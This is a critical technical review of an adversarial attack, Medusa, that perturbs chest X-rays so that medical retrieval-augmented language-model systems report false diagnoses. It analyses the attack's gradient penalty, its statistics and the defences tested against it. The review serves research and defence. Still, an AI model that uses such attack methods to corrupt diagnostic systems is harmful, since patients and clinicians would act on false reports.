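The most similar method for training predictors is Inter Gradient Alignment (IGA), introduced in *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020). Suppose one copy of a predictor takes a small training step on a single environment and another copy takes a step of the same size on the average of all environments. IGA's penalty, the variance of the gradients across environments, approximates how much the two copies' predictions would then differ. This approximation relies on all environments sharing the same parameters θ.

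In an attack, all the surrogates act on the same δ. The direct counterpart of IGA would therefore compare gradients with respect to δ, which are the same as gradients with respect to the picture's pixels. Medusa compares gradients with respect to v_k, and each v_k exists only inside its own surrogate. The two kinds of gradient are related by the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\delta L_k = J_k^\top g_k$$

where J_k is the matrix that describes how surrogate k's embedding responds to small changes in the pixels. These matrices differ between surrogates, so equal embedding gradients do not imply equal pixel gradients. For example, suppose a picture has two pixels and each surrogate has an embedding with a single number. One surrogate's embedding copies the first pixel and the other's copies the second. If both want their embedding to rise at the same rate, the penalty is 0, although the surrogates respond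 to entirely different pixels.

Several further consequences follow from the formulas. They are not findings of the paper, and Shang and colleagues do not discuss them.

### The penalty depends on arbitrary coordinates

An image-text model uses its embeddings only to compare them with one another. Rotating all its image and text embeddings in the same way leaves every angle between them unchanged, so the model returns the same reports for every picture and every perturbation has the same effect on it. However, the gradient with respect to the embedding rotates too.

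If two surrogates both have the gradient (1, 0), their average is (1, 0) and the penalty is 0. Rotating one model's embeddings by 90° turns its gradient into (0, 1). The average becomes (½, ½), each gradient is at a squared distance of ½ from it, and the penalty is ½. A rotation by 180° would raise the penalty to 1. Rotation therefore changes the optimiser's objective even though nothing about the attack has changed.

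Rescaling has a similar effect. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) points out that cosine similarity stays the same under rotations, reflections and rescaling. If one of the two surrogates produced image embeddings twice as long, its similarities would not change, but its gradient would halve and the penalty would rise from 0 to 1/16. The formula also requires all embeddings to have the same number of entries, because otherwise the gradients cannot be averaged.

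Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, found that separately trained models approximately differ by such a rotation. They compared three pairs of general-purpose image-text models on photographs of cats and dogs. Before any adjustment, the cosine similarity between the two models' embeddings of the same photograph was close to zero. After a single rotation (in their method, possibly combined with a reflection), it rose to between about 0.8 and 0.9.

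Gupta and colleagues subtracted each model's average embedding, then fitted the rotation on images alone. The same rotation also brought the two models' text embeddings much closer together. More flexible transformations matched the images better but transferred poorly to texts. Image-text similarities within each model were largely the same across models. The models therefore shared much of the structure that matters for retrieval but represented it in different coordinates.

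This happened even when the models shared an architecture, as one of the three pairs consisted of two CLIP models with the same design but different training data. Three of the four models from which Medusa draws its surrogates also have the same type of image encoder but differ in their text encoders and training data. Gupta and colleagues did not test medical models or measure gradients, so the size of the effect in Medusa is uncertain. The objection would be weaker for models fine-tuned from a common starting point, since these may keep roughly the same coordinates.

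If the coordinates are unrelated, the penalty mostly measures something other than disagreement. The variance of the gradients is their average squared length minus the squared length of their average:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert g_k - \bar g\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert g_k\rVert^2 - \lVert \bar g\rVert^2$$

In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually almost orthogonal. For K mutually orthogonal gradients, the right-hand side equals (1 − 1/K) times their average squared length, or two thirds of it for three surrogates. The penalty then depends only on how large the gradients are. Apart from the constant factor, it has the same form as the IRM penalty given by Chen and colleagues, except that the gradients are taken with respect to embeddings instead of a classifier.

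### The penalty fades once the surrogates are fooled

The size of the gradients depends mainly on how far the attack has already succeeded. Let p be the true report's softmax share on one surrogate, and let q_r be false report r's share among the false reports only, so that the q_r add up to 1. Differentiating the attack loss gives

$$\nabla_v L = \frac{p}{\tau}\Big(\nabla_v s_0 - \sum_{r=1}^{m} q_r \nabla_v s_r\Big)$$

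The expression in brackets points towards the true report and away from a weighted mix of the false ones. The attacker lowers the loss by moving the embedding in the opposite direction. The factor p in front scales the whole gradient by the true report's share. Contrastive losses generally behave this way. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (Wang and Liu, 2020) derives the same pattern for ordinary training, where the pull towards the matching item is proportional to the total share of the non-matching items. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives the corresponding formula for the gradient with respect to the embedding.

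At a temperature of 0.07, the true report's share falls quickly. With a single false report that leads the true one by 0.3 in cosine similarity, it is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.3/0.07}} \approx 1.4\%$$

The table covers the attack from a point where the true report leads by 0.3 to a point where the false report leads by 0.3. The last column gives the factor by which the squared gradient changes.

| Lead of the false report | True report's share p | Attack loss | (p/τ)² |
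|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 98.6% | 4.30 | 199 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 19.3% | 0.21 | 7.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 0.014 | 0.038 |

Over this range the loss falls by a factor of about 300 and the squared gradient factor by a factor of about 5,300, so by the end the penalty has little influence, even relative to the loss. Adding false reports makes the penalty fade sooner. With five false reports, each leading by 0.3, the true report's share is below 0.3%.

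How the penalty changes before that point depends on the coordinates. Suppose two surrogates have embeddings of length 1, and there is one false report, whose cosine similarity to the true one is 0.5. On each surrogate, the true report scores 0.3 higher than the false one before δ fools the surrogate and 0.3 lower afterwards.

| Surrogates fooled | Penalty if the gradients are parallel | Penalty if they are orthogonal |
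|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 90 |
| one | 44 | 45 |
| both | 0 | 0.02 |

The middle column is close to what Shang and colleagues intend. The penalty is high when δ fools one surrogate and not the other, so it favours equal success on both. In the right-hand column, the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of surrogates that δ has not yet fooled, which the attack loss already reflects. The penalty is not negligible early on, because with λ = 0.1 its value of 90 adds 9 to an average loss of 4.3.

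A penalty of this second type could still improve an attack, because it gives extra weight to surrogates that are harder to fool. Shang and colleagues report higher success rates with the penalty than without it, but we cannot tell from that result alone whether invariance or the extra weight is responsible.

The same fading occurs in targeted attacks on classifiers. *S$^4$ST* (2024) reports that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes as the surrogate assigns a higher probability to the attacker's chosen label. One remedy it mentions is to maximise the label's raw score, without the softmax. The equivalent here would be to use the difference between the similarities. Wang and Liu show that the contrastive loss approaches this difference, apart from constants, as the temperature becomes very high. As the temperature approaches zero, by contrast, the gradient of Medusa's loss vanishes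 as soon as the closest false report has a higher similarity than the true one.

Low temperatures also affect the direction of the gradient. At τ = 0.07, a false report that is 0.1 closer to the picture than another receives about 81% of the weight shared between the two, and one that is 0.2 closer receives about 95%. Each surrogate therefore pulls the picture mainly towards the false report it already places nearest, which may differ between surrogates. If the surrogates' coordinates matched, the penalty would discourage such differences while the gradients were still large.

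### The penalties in the three-model example

All surrogates receive the same picture, so their gradients with respect to the pixels share the same coordinates. The example with three linear models tests whether this is enough. Surrogate A has weights (1, 3, −1), surrogate B has weights (1, −1, 3), and the attacker wants to lower the scores. The averaged gradient gives the step (−1, −1, −1), which does not lower the target's score, while the step (−1, 0, 0) lowers the scores of all three models.

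If the attack loss is the score itself, the gradients with respect to the input are the weights. Their average is (1, 1, 1), and each differs from it by 2 in the second and third values, in opposite directions. The gradient-variance penalty is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert(0, 2, -2)\rVert^2 + \lVert(0, -2, 2)\rVert^2\big) = 8$$

This is true for every δ, so the penalty always adds 8λ to the loss. That does not change which δ is best, however large λ is, and the attacker still chooses (−1, −1, −1). The penalty reflects the disagreement between A and B but does not help the attacker avoid the values on which they disagree.

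A gradient penalty can influence δ only if the gradients change as δ changes. In the IRM example with one cause and one effect, the gradients varied because the squared error made each one depend on the rule's coefficients. With a linear score, the gradients are the same for every δ.

The softmax in Medusa's loss adds the missing curvature, but it makes the penalty a worse guide in this example. Let each model's score s start at 0, and let the attack loss be log(1 + eˢ), which has the same shape as Medusa's loss with a single false report. The gradient is now the model's weights multiplied by 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), a factor that shrinks as the score falls. At (−1, −1, −1) both surrogates have a score of −3 and the penalty is 0.018, while at (−1, 0, 0) both have a score of −1 and the penalty is 0.58. The penalty is therefore lower for the step that fails on the target, because that step fools the surrogates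 more thoroughly.

Equalising the losses, as V-REx does, works no better. The two surrogates' scores are equal whenever δ changes the second and third values by the same amount. Both steps do this, so the variance of the losses is 0 for each. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* proves that V-REx forces the losses to be exactly equal as its weight grows without limit. Even under that constraint, (−1, −1, −1) is still the best choice because it gives the lowest equal scores.

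The AND-mask does find the shared step. A and B have the same sign only for the first value, so the mask sets the other two entries of the averaged gradient to zero, and the signed step is (−1, 0, 0). *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) compares averaging to a logical OR, because a strong signal from one environment is enough to produce an update, whereas the mask requires the environments to agree. In the example, B's weight of 3 on the third value outweighs A's weight of −1 in the average, but the mask sets that entry to zero because the signs differ.

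| Method | δ it leads to | Change in the target's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−1, −1, −1) | +2 |
| Input-gradient variance, linear loss | (−1, −1, −1) | +2 |
| Equal losses | (−1, −1, −1) | +2 |
| AND-mask | (−1, 0, 0) | −1 |

The mask works in this example because the surrogates disagree in sign. If A had the weights (1, 3, 1) and B had (1, 1, 3), all the signs would match, the mask would keep every value, and the target's score would again rise by 2. *SAND-mask* (2021) extends the mask to check whether the gradients also agree in size, which would reduce the weight of the second and third values here.

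Signs can also agree by chance. If four surrogates had unrelated gradients, all four signs would still match on one pixel value in eight, or about 18,800 of the values in a 224 by 224 colour image. The mask would keep all of them, whether or not they reflected a shared weakness.

### A literal IRMv1 penalty would also vanish

Could the attacker use IRMv1 itself? A direct way would be to multiply all of a surrogate's similarity scores by a dummy number w, set w to 1, and penalise the squared derivative of the loss with respect to w. All the surrogates would then have the same dummy classifier, and the result would not depend on the coordinates of their embeddings. For one false report that leads the true one by d, the derivative is

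$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} = -\frac{p}{\tau}\, d$$

The squared derivative again contains the factor p, so it is about 18 when the true report leads by 0.3 but only about 0.003 when the false report leads by the same amount. If δ gives the false report a clear lead on every surrogate, the penalty is close to zero on all of them, whatever features of the picture δ exploits.

The penalty is also zero at an exact tie, where d = 0. Rescaling two equal scores leaves them equal, so the derivative is zero even though the surrogate ranks neither report above the other. As the false report's lead grows, the penalty rises to about 0.08, at a lead of roughly 0.09, and then declines. An optimiser would have to cross this small barrier to get from a tie to a clear success, although the attack loss would normally be enough to push it over.

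IRMv1 has the same weakness when it trains predictors. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) shows that, for linear models that can separate all their training examples, the IRMv1 penalty approaches 0 as the margin (the distance by which the examples clear the decision boundary) grows without limit. It also cites earlier proofs that IRMv1 and ERM have the same solutions whenever zero loss is attainable.

This is the usual situation for attacks, since iterative ensemble attacks fool their own surrogates on nearly every picture, whether or not the attacks transfer. In the three-model example with the loss log(1 + eˢ), the dummy-scale penalty is 0.020 at (−1, −1, −1) and 0.072 at (−1, 0, 0), so it too favours the wrong step. Because cosine similarity is bounded, the penalty in Medusa would become very small without reaching zero.

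### What a better-defined penalty would compare

Surrogates can be compared meaningfully only on quantities that refer to the same thing in each of them, such as their scores for the same reports. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* describes each item by its cosine similarities to a fixed set of reference items, which makes separately trained models comparable. The true and false reports could serve as the reference items here. A penalty based on the surrogates' scores would detect when they favour different false reports, but not whether they make the same mistake for the same reason, because different changes to the picture can produce identical scores.

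A second option is to keep the embedding gradients but first rotate each surrogate's embeddings into common coordinates, as Gupta and colleagues do. This would remove most of the arbitrary difference between models, but it would still leave out J_k, which describes how each surrogate's embedding responds to the pixels.

Gradients with respect to the pixels include that response and have the same meaning in every surrogate, so they come closest to the reasoning behind IGA. Their variance would still shrink as the attack succeeded, and it would still mostly measure their size if they were as close to orthogonal as the gradients Liu and colleagues observed in image classifiers. Comparing only the gradients' directions, using the cosine of the angle between them, avoids both problems as long as the gradients are not exactly zero.

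*Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) measures agreement in this way. Its attack, designed to find weaknesses the surrogates share, produced higher cosine similarities than a momentum attack, both among the surrogates and between the surrogates and models left out of the attack. The cosine is therefore a plausible sign of a shared weakness, but this result does not show that a penalty on the cosine would find one. In the three-model example, the cosine between A's and B's gradients is about −0.45 at every δ, so a penalty on it would not change with δ, just as the variance stays at 8.

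## Did adding the penalty improve transfer in experiments?

Medusa succeeded more often with the penalty than without it in all twelve comparisons that Shang and colleagues report, by about eight percentage points on average. At the same perturbation budget, Medusa beat two older attacks by up to 61 points, but the penalty accounts for only a small part of that lead. Their paper appears to be the only direct evidence that an IRM-style penalty improves transfer.

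### One hundred X-rays and six target systems

Shang and colleagues took 100 normal chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of X-rays and their reports, and confirmed that the question-answering system labelled them normal. The attacker had to make the system diagnose pneumonia in one task and oedema, a build-up of fluid, in the other.

For each task, the database held 1,000 reports of the disease and 1,000 normal reports. The retriever returned five of them, and the generator, a language model, used these to write a new report. Shang and colleagues combined three retrievers (PMC-CLIP, MONET and BiomedCLIP) with two generators (LLaVA and its medical version, LLaVA-Med) to make six target systems. The surrogates were three medical image-text models (MGVLA, MedCLIP and LoVT) and the general-purpose CLIP.

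The older attacks were ENS and SVRE. ENS is the averaging attack of Liu and colleagues. SVRE, from Xiong and colleagues, corrects each update for differences between the surrogates' gradients.

Another language model, DeepSeek, classified each generated report by whether it indicated the disease. To check its classifications, three annotators with medical expertise labelled 500 reports, and DeepSeek matched their majority label on 96.6%. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged 6 of 250 normal reports and missed 11 of 250 reports of disease. Errors at these rates would make the measured difference between two attacks about 7% smaller than the real one. They could explain the penalty's advantage only if DeepSeek made more errors on one version's reports than on the other's. They matter for very low scores, because an attack that never worked would still score about 2.4%.

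Language models agree less closely on some other judging tasks. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), which tests attacks on image captions, compared four models as judges on 100 examples and found that pairs agreed 90.2% of the time on average. A yes-or-no question about a diagnosis is probably easier to judge, and Medusa's check against human experts is more informative than agreement between models.

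DeepSeek was told to count any definite indication of the disease as a success, even if the report contradicted itself. In one published example, at ε = 32/255, the report gives a diagnosis of pneumonia in both lungs but also describes the lungs as clear. A doctor would therefore probably question some of the reports counted as successes.

### Results without the penalty

Shang and colleagues repeated the pneumonia task at ε = 8/255 without the penalty, without the CLIP surrogate and without either. The table also includes the older attacks at the same ε.

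| Retriever and generator | Full Medusa | No penalty | No CLIP | Neither | ENS | SVRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP, LLaVA-Med | 98% | 89% | 92% | 84% | 96% | 93% |
| MONET, LLaVA-Med | 63% | 58% | 62% | 51% | 2% | 2% |
| BiomedCLIP, LLaVA-Med | 66% | 59% | 63% | 55% | 31% | 27% |
| PMC-CLIP, LLaVA | 90% | 81% | 84% | 77% | 84% | 90% |
| MONET, LLaVA | 62% | 51% | 55% | 47% | 2% | 5% |
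| BiomedCLIP, LLaVA | 57% | 52% | 54% | 46% | 26% | 24% |
| Mean | 72.7% | 65.0% | 68.3% | 60.0% | 40.2% | 40.2% |

Removing the penalty lowered the mean success rate by 7.7 points when CLIP was among the surrogates and by 8.3 points when it was not. Removing CLIP lowered it by 4.3 points with the penalty and by 5.0 without it. In these results, the penalty helped more than adding CLIP as a fourth surrogate, and its effect was about the same with or without CLIP.

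If the penalty works by steering δ away from weaknesses peculiar to the surrogates, it should help most on the targets least like the surrogates. PMC-CLIP has the same type of image encoder as three of the four surrogates, BiomedCLIP has a larger transformer, and MONET has a convolutional network. The penalty's average gain was 9 points on PMC-CLIP, 6 on BiomedCLIP and 8 on MONET. These gains do not follow the expected pattern, but with so few pictures, the experiment could easily have missed it.

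### How much of the difference could be chance?

Each percentage is a count out of 100 pictures, so removing the penalty reduced the number of successes by 5 to 11 on each system. The next table gives p-values calculated from the published percentages. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the penalty had no effect.

| Retriever and generator | Successes lost without the penalty | p-value, treating the samples as separate | Lowest possible p-value, using the same pictures |
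|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-CLIP, LLaVA-Med | 9 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| MONET, LLaVA-Med | 5 | 47% | 6% |
| BiomedCLIP, LLaVA-Med | 7 | 31% | 1.6% |
| PMC-CLIP, LLaVA | 9 | 7% | 0.4% |
| MONET, LLaVA | 11 | 12% | 0.1% |
| BiomedCLIP, LLaVA | 5 | 48% | 6% |

The third column gives p-values calculated as if each version had attacked its own set of 100 pictures. Only one of the six is below the usual 5% threshold, and multiplying it by six, a standard correction for six comparisons, raises it to 5.9%.

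The attacks with and without the penalty used the same pictures, so a more sensitive test can compare only the pictures where their outcomes differed. Suppose that on MONET with LLaVA-Med the penalty turned five failures into successes and no successes into failures. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all five going the same way would be 2 × (½)⁵, or about 6%. If the penalty instead turned 20 failures into successes and 15 successes into failures, the net gain would still be five, but the evidence that the penalty helped would be much weaker.

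The last column gives p-values for the most favourable case, in which the penalty never turned a successful attack into a failure. Four of the six are below 5%. The actual p-values depend on outcomes for individual pictures, which Shang and colleagues do not report. Only the p-value for PMC-CLIP with LLaVA-Med is certain to be below 5%, because so few attacks failed there that it cannot exceed 2.2%.

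All twelve comparisons point the same way, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Chance alone would make twelve independent comparisons agree about once in 2,000 experiments. These twelve share the same 100 pictures and largely the same surrogates, and each retriever appears with both generators. If the surrogates were also the same for every target, as the paper's main description suggests, each version needed only one perturbation per picture. The six comparisons in the table would then test the same two sets of 100 perturbed pictures on six related systems.

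This overlap affects how precisely the results determine the average effect. If all six comparisons were independent, the 95% margin around the mean of 7.7 points would be about ±5. If each picture tended to succeed or fail on all six systems together, the margin would be about ±12, and the interval would include zero. Both margins ignore the matching of pictures between versions. Accounting for it would probably narrow them.

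Most of the individual comparisons were not significant, but they were too small to show that the penalty does nothing. If it raised success from 65% to 72.7%, a test with 100 separate pictures per version would detect the improvement only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take about 570 pictures per version. In most of its tests, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a study of transfer between defended systems, used 500 pictures that every surrogate and target handled correctly before the attack.

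Medusa's other results suggest how much its success rates can vary. On MONET with LLaVA, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered success from 62% to 51%, even though the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. This fall is as large as the biggest effect of removing the penalty. It is not necessarily noise, because a larger budget can harm transfer if the extra change fits only the surrogates.

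The pneumonia results also contain an unexplained repetition. Of the 18 success rates that Shang and colleagues report for the three attacks at ε = 2/255, nine reappear in the same positions at 8/255. No other pair of budgets shares more than four values. This may be a coincidence or a copying error, and it matters here because the tests without the penalty also used 8/255.

Shang and colleagues report no repeated runs. The published algorithm starts from δ = 0 and involves no random choices, so rerunning it on the same surrogates should produce almost the same perturbations. Repeating the experiment with retrained surrogates or new images would be more useful. Katzir and Elovici found that retraining a surrogate from different random weights often changed which perturbations transferred.

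The benefit of IRM itself can vary considerably between runs. On the photographs in DomainNet, a collection of pictures in several styles, Ramé and colleagues report scores of 59.6% ± 0.1 for ERM and 48.2% ± 5.2 for IRM. The task and penalty are different there, but IRM's wide error margin is a reason not to rely on a single run.

### Why Medusa did so much better than the older attacks

On MONET with LLaVA-Med, the older attacks ENS and SVRE both scored 2%, no more than DeepSeek's errors alone would produce. Medusa scored 63%. When Shang and colleagues removed the penalty, it scored 58%, and when they also removed CLIP, it scored 51%. Thus 49 points of Medusa's 61-point lead over the older attacks remained without either component.

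Medusa's lead over ENS and SVRE most likely comes from its attack loss. According to the paper's appendix, ENS and SVRE used an untargeted loss, which only moves the image away from its true report. But an attack counted as successful only if the system diagnosed one particular disease, and Medusa's loss also moves the image towards reports of that disease. An image moved away from one normal report can remain close to many other normal reports in the database, in which case the system would still call the X-ray normal.

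Medusa without the penalty is a better comparison for ENS's averaging because it averages the same targeted loss over the surrogates, but it also keeps Medusa's two-phase schedule. Shang and colleagues did not test the loss and the schedule separately, so their results do not show how much each contributed.

Another problem with the SVRE comparison is that the update formula in the appendix adds the running gradient estimate twice, which doubles the weight of the earliest gradients at every step. In code that followed this formula, the first few gradients would determine most of the perturbation. The formula may be a misprint, but if Shang and colleagues ran it as written, SVRE was at a serious disadvantage.

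The results differed on PMC-CLIP, where ENS reached 96% with LLaVA-Med, compared with 89% for Medusa without the penalty and 84% for Medusa without either addition. The only difference with a p-value below 5% in the test on separate samples therefore comes from a target that plain averaging (ENS) already fooled almost every time. The penalty improved Medusa on this target but was not necessary for transfer.

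Medusa was the strongest attack on MONET and BiomedCLIP at every budget and on both tasks. On PMC-CLIP, at least one older attack beat it in 5 of 20 settings and tied it in 4. The paper's abstract reports an average success rate above 90% "under appropriate parameter configuration". At the largest budget, 32/255, the average over the three retrievers was 93% for pneumonia with LLaVA-Med, but 82% to 83% for the other three combinations of task and generator.

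Shang and colleagues interpret the high scores on PMC-CLIP as a sign that this retriever is less robust, but its similarity to the surrogates could also explain them. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, the target was LLaVA, whose image encoder is CLIP-L/14. The new attack succeeded 55.4% of the time with that encoder as the surrogate, but only 19.6% of the time with DINOv2-B, a model from a different family. It beat an earlier attack by 9.4 points with the matching surrogate and only slightly with DINOv2-B.

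*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise found that a favourable choice of surrogate can produce high transfer rates by itself, and that common tests can therefore overstate how well an attack transfers. PMC-CLIP matches Medusa's surrogates less closely than the CLIP-L/14 surrogate matched LLaVA, since it shares only the type of encoder with them. A fair comparison between attacks would still need to use the same surrogates for each attack.

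If the generator, LLaVA, receives the perturbed picture along with the retrieved reports, δ may mislead it directly through its image encoder, which belongs to the same family as the CLIP surrogate. Some of the attack's successes would then not depend on retrieval. Giving LLaVA the perturbed picture with the reports retrieved for the clean picture could test this.

Shang and colleagues measured retrieval separately, by counting the pneumonia reports among the five the retriever returned. Medusa usually beat the older attacks on this measure too, although all three attacks scored similarly on PMC-CLIP. The researchers used the count only to compare complete attacks, but it could also have provided a more sensitive test of the penalty, because a count from 0 to 5 for each picture contains more information than a yes or no.

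### Which procedure produced the results?

Shang and colleagues do not make clear how often the penalty was active. The printed algorithm uses it only in the 5 inner steps, out of 105 steps in total, but the main text cites the equation that includes the penalty for both the inner and outer steps, which would make it active in all 105. If the 5 inner steps were instead repeated before each of the 100 outer steps, the penalty would be active in 500 of 600 steps.

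If only five steps used the penalty, a 7.7-point difference would probably reflect a better starting point or the momentum carried into later steps. If every step used it, the test would be closer to what the paper's argument describes. Shang and colleagues link to their code, which should show which version they ran.

The paper also describes the surrogates in more than one way. It lists MGVLA, MedCLIP, LoVT and CLIP, all different from the three target retrievers. It then describes a leave-one-out procedure, in which one of three medical models is the target and the other two are surrogates. But the results tables contain no attacks on MGVLA, MedCLIP or LoVT. The appendix applies leave-one-out to the target retrievers instead. When PMC-CLIP is the target, "the remaining models" and CLIP form the ensemble. MONET and BiomedCLIP may therefore have helped produce the attack on PMC-CLIP.

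The leave-one-out description also conflicts with the test without CLIP. Only two medical surrogates would remain, and the algorithm divides the surrogates into a training set and a held-out set, so each set would contain one model. The average gradient over a training set of one model is that model's own gradient, so

$$\lVert g_1 - \bar g \rVert^2 = \lVert g_1 - g_1 \rVert^2 = 0$$

The penalty would then have no effect, yet removing it lowered success by an average of 8.3 points. Either Shang and colleagues used a different arrangement for this test, or something other than the penalty caused the difference. With all three medical models as surrogates, two could have formed the training set and one the held-out set.

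Shang and colleagues set λ, the penalty's weight, to 0.1 and give no results for other values. If they chose this value based on performance on the three target retrievers, the reported gain is probably too high, because an attacker facing an unknown model could not choose λ that way. Choosing λ on some retrievers and testing on others would give a fairer estimate.

Even if the gain were reliable, its cause would be uncertain, because Shang and colleagues tested no other penalty. Penalising only the lengths of the gradients would test whether the gain comes from putting extra weight on surrogates that δ has not yet fooled.

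Another test would be to apply a different random rotation to each surrogate's embeddings, which changes the penalty but not the attack loss. If the gain in transfer stayed the same, it probably didn't come from agreement between the embedding gradients. If the gain disappeared, the original coordinates must have carried useful information.

### Defences that clean the picture

Shang and colleagues also tested four defences that process the picture before it reaches the system. Random resizing and padding shifts the perturbation relative to the pixels. Reducing the colour depth removes fine differences between pixel values. ComDefend compresses and reconstructs the picture with a neural network. DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, which can generate realistic pictures from noise. In the table, the first number in each cell is for LLaVA-Med and the second is for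 LLaVA.

| Defence | Medusa | ENS | SVRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 52%, 51% | 20%, 17% | 21%, 21% |
| Reduced colour depth | 55%, 51% | 29%, 22% | 24%, 21% |
| ComDefend | 57%, 44% | 31%, 25% | 22%, 19% |
| DiffPure | 43%, 39% | 19%, 18% | 17%, 14% |

Medusa kept a clear lead under every defence. It is harder to judge how much the defences lowered its success, because the paper does not state which retriever or budget these results are for. The defences reduced Medusa's success by 19 to 33 points if the results are averages over the three retrievers at 8/255, or by 6 to 23 points if they are for BiomedCLIP alone at that budget.

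The defences themselves might also cause false diagnoses, since reconstructing an X-ray can change medically important detail. Shang and colleagues do not report how often the systems diagnosed pneumonia in the 100 original X-rays after each defence, so some of Medusa's 43% under DiffPure could be due to DiffPure. They also did not test Medusa without the penalty against any defence, so these results do not show whether the penalty makes perturbations harder to remove.

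### Related experiments

Other papers apply similar ideas without testing the same penalty. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) presents its attack, HEAT, as the first ensemble attack based on domain generalisation, the field IRM belongs to. HEAT weights each surrogate by how stable its gradient directions are and how they differ from those of the other surrogates. It treats diversity between surrogates as useful, whereas Medusa's penalty discourages differences between their gradients, so good results for HEAT would not be evidence for Medusa's penalty.

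In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study attacks on the same kind of medical system that use harmful content in the retrieval database. The attacker in Medusa instead changes the picture and leaves the database alone.

The closest positive result with a penalty from the IRM family comes from training models to resist attacks. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022) treats each type of attack as an environment and uses V-REx to make the model's losses more equal across attacks. It found consistent benefits across datasets and architectures, including against attacks not used in training, even though domain generalisation methods often fail to improve on ERM and the perturbations keep changing as the model trains.

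That setting is closer than Medusa's to the original IRM setting, because each environment supplies many pictures. V-REx also compares losses, which don't depend on the coordinates of any embedding.

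## Which known failures of invariant risk minimisation carry over to attacks?

IRM has a mixed record for its original purpose, which matters because there is so little direct evidence on attacks. In some known cases, IRM or its practical version, IRMv1, keeps the features it should discard. On photographs, IRM rarely beats empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

These results concern predictors trained on samples of data, whereas an attack fits one perturbation δ to a few fixed models. Some of the proofs use only linear algebra or calculus and apply to δ almost unchanged. Others assume a predictor that can treat different inputs differently, or a label that varies by chance, so they are only analogies for attacks.

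### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs. In their model the label y is +1 or −1, and two groups of features depend on it:

$$z_c \sim N(y\mu_c,\, \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\mu_e,\, \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The invariant features z_c have the same distribution in every environment. The mean and variance of the d_e environmental features z_e change between environments. The learner observes a mixture of both sets of features and has unlimited data from each of E environments.

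If the mixture is linear, IRM's best solution is the invariant predictor exactly when the number of environments, E, is greater than the number of environmental features, d_e. Ten environmental features therefore require at least eleven environments. With fewer, some predictor that relies on environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower risk than the invariant predictor, which makes it a better solution under IRM.

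The proof relies on finding a weighted sum of environmental features, p · z_e, for which p · μ_e / σ_e² is the same in every environment. The best classifier for that sum is then the same in every environment, so the sum appears invariant. Each environment after the first adds one equation that p must satisfy, and p has d_e entries. A non-zero p therefore exists whenever E − 1 is less than d_e.

The same count applies to linear surrogates. In the three-model example, surrogate A has weights (1, 3, −1), surrogate B has (1, −1, 3) and the target has (1, −2, −1). The models share the first weight and differ in the other two, so three surrogates are needed and there are only two. Lowering the second and third values by 1 lowers both surrogates' scores by 2 and raises the target's by 3. This step does not use the shared weight, yet it lowers the surrogates' scores more than the shared step (−1,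 0, 0), which lowers them by only 1. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a similar result for predictors: if the environmental features are informative enough, a predictor that uses only those features can beat the invariant one in training.

If we add a surrogate C with weights (1, 3, 3), any change to the second or third value affects the three surrogates unequally. An attack that must lower all three scores equally will therefore choose (−1, 0, 0). An attack that only averages the scores still chooses (−1, −1, −1), so adding C helps only when the attack also requires equal reductions.

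For linear models, then, the theorem also applies to attacks. If models differ along d_e independent directions, K surrogates leave at least d_e − K + 1 independent directions that affect all the surrogates equally but may affect a new model differently. If models differ along 100 directions, for example, four surrogates leave at least 97. Real networks are not linear, so the count holds only for small changes around one image. It still suggests that the usual two to four surrogates are far too few to identify a shared weakness from their agreement alone.

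For features that mix non-linearly, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features near the training data and follows the ERM rule everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, the predictor can follow ERM on fewer than four training examples in a million, which adds almost nothing to the penalty. In a test environment far from all the training environments, it follows ERM on almost every example. If the environmental features also reverse their link to the label there, its error rate can be about 97%.

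This proof does not carry over, because δ is a fixed change to one image and cannot vary from one input to another. But it suggests, by analogy, that agreement among surrogates is weak evidence about a target unlike any of them.

### A rule that passes the test without being invariant

IRMv1 can also fail with any number of environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows this by reducing Coloured MNIST to two inputs, X₁ for the digit's shape and X₂ for its colour. The label Y and both inputs are each +1 or −1, and Y takes either value with equal probability. X₁ has the opposite sign to Y in 10% of cases. X₂ has the opposite sign in a fraction β of cases, which is 20% in one training environment and 25% in the other. With half the squared error as the loss, the best invariant rule is 0.8X₁.

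With a very heavy penalty, IRMv1 accepts only rules for which a slight rescaling would not lower the loss in any environment. For a rule aX₁ + bX₂, this means

$$a^2 + b^2 - 0.8a = c\,b\,(1 - 1.6a), \qquad c = 1 - 2\beta$$

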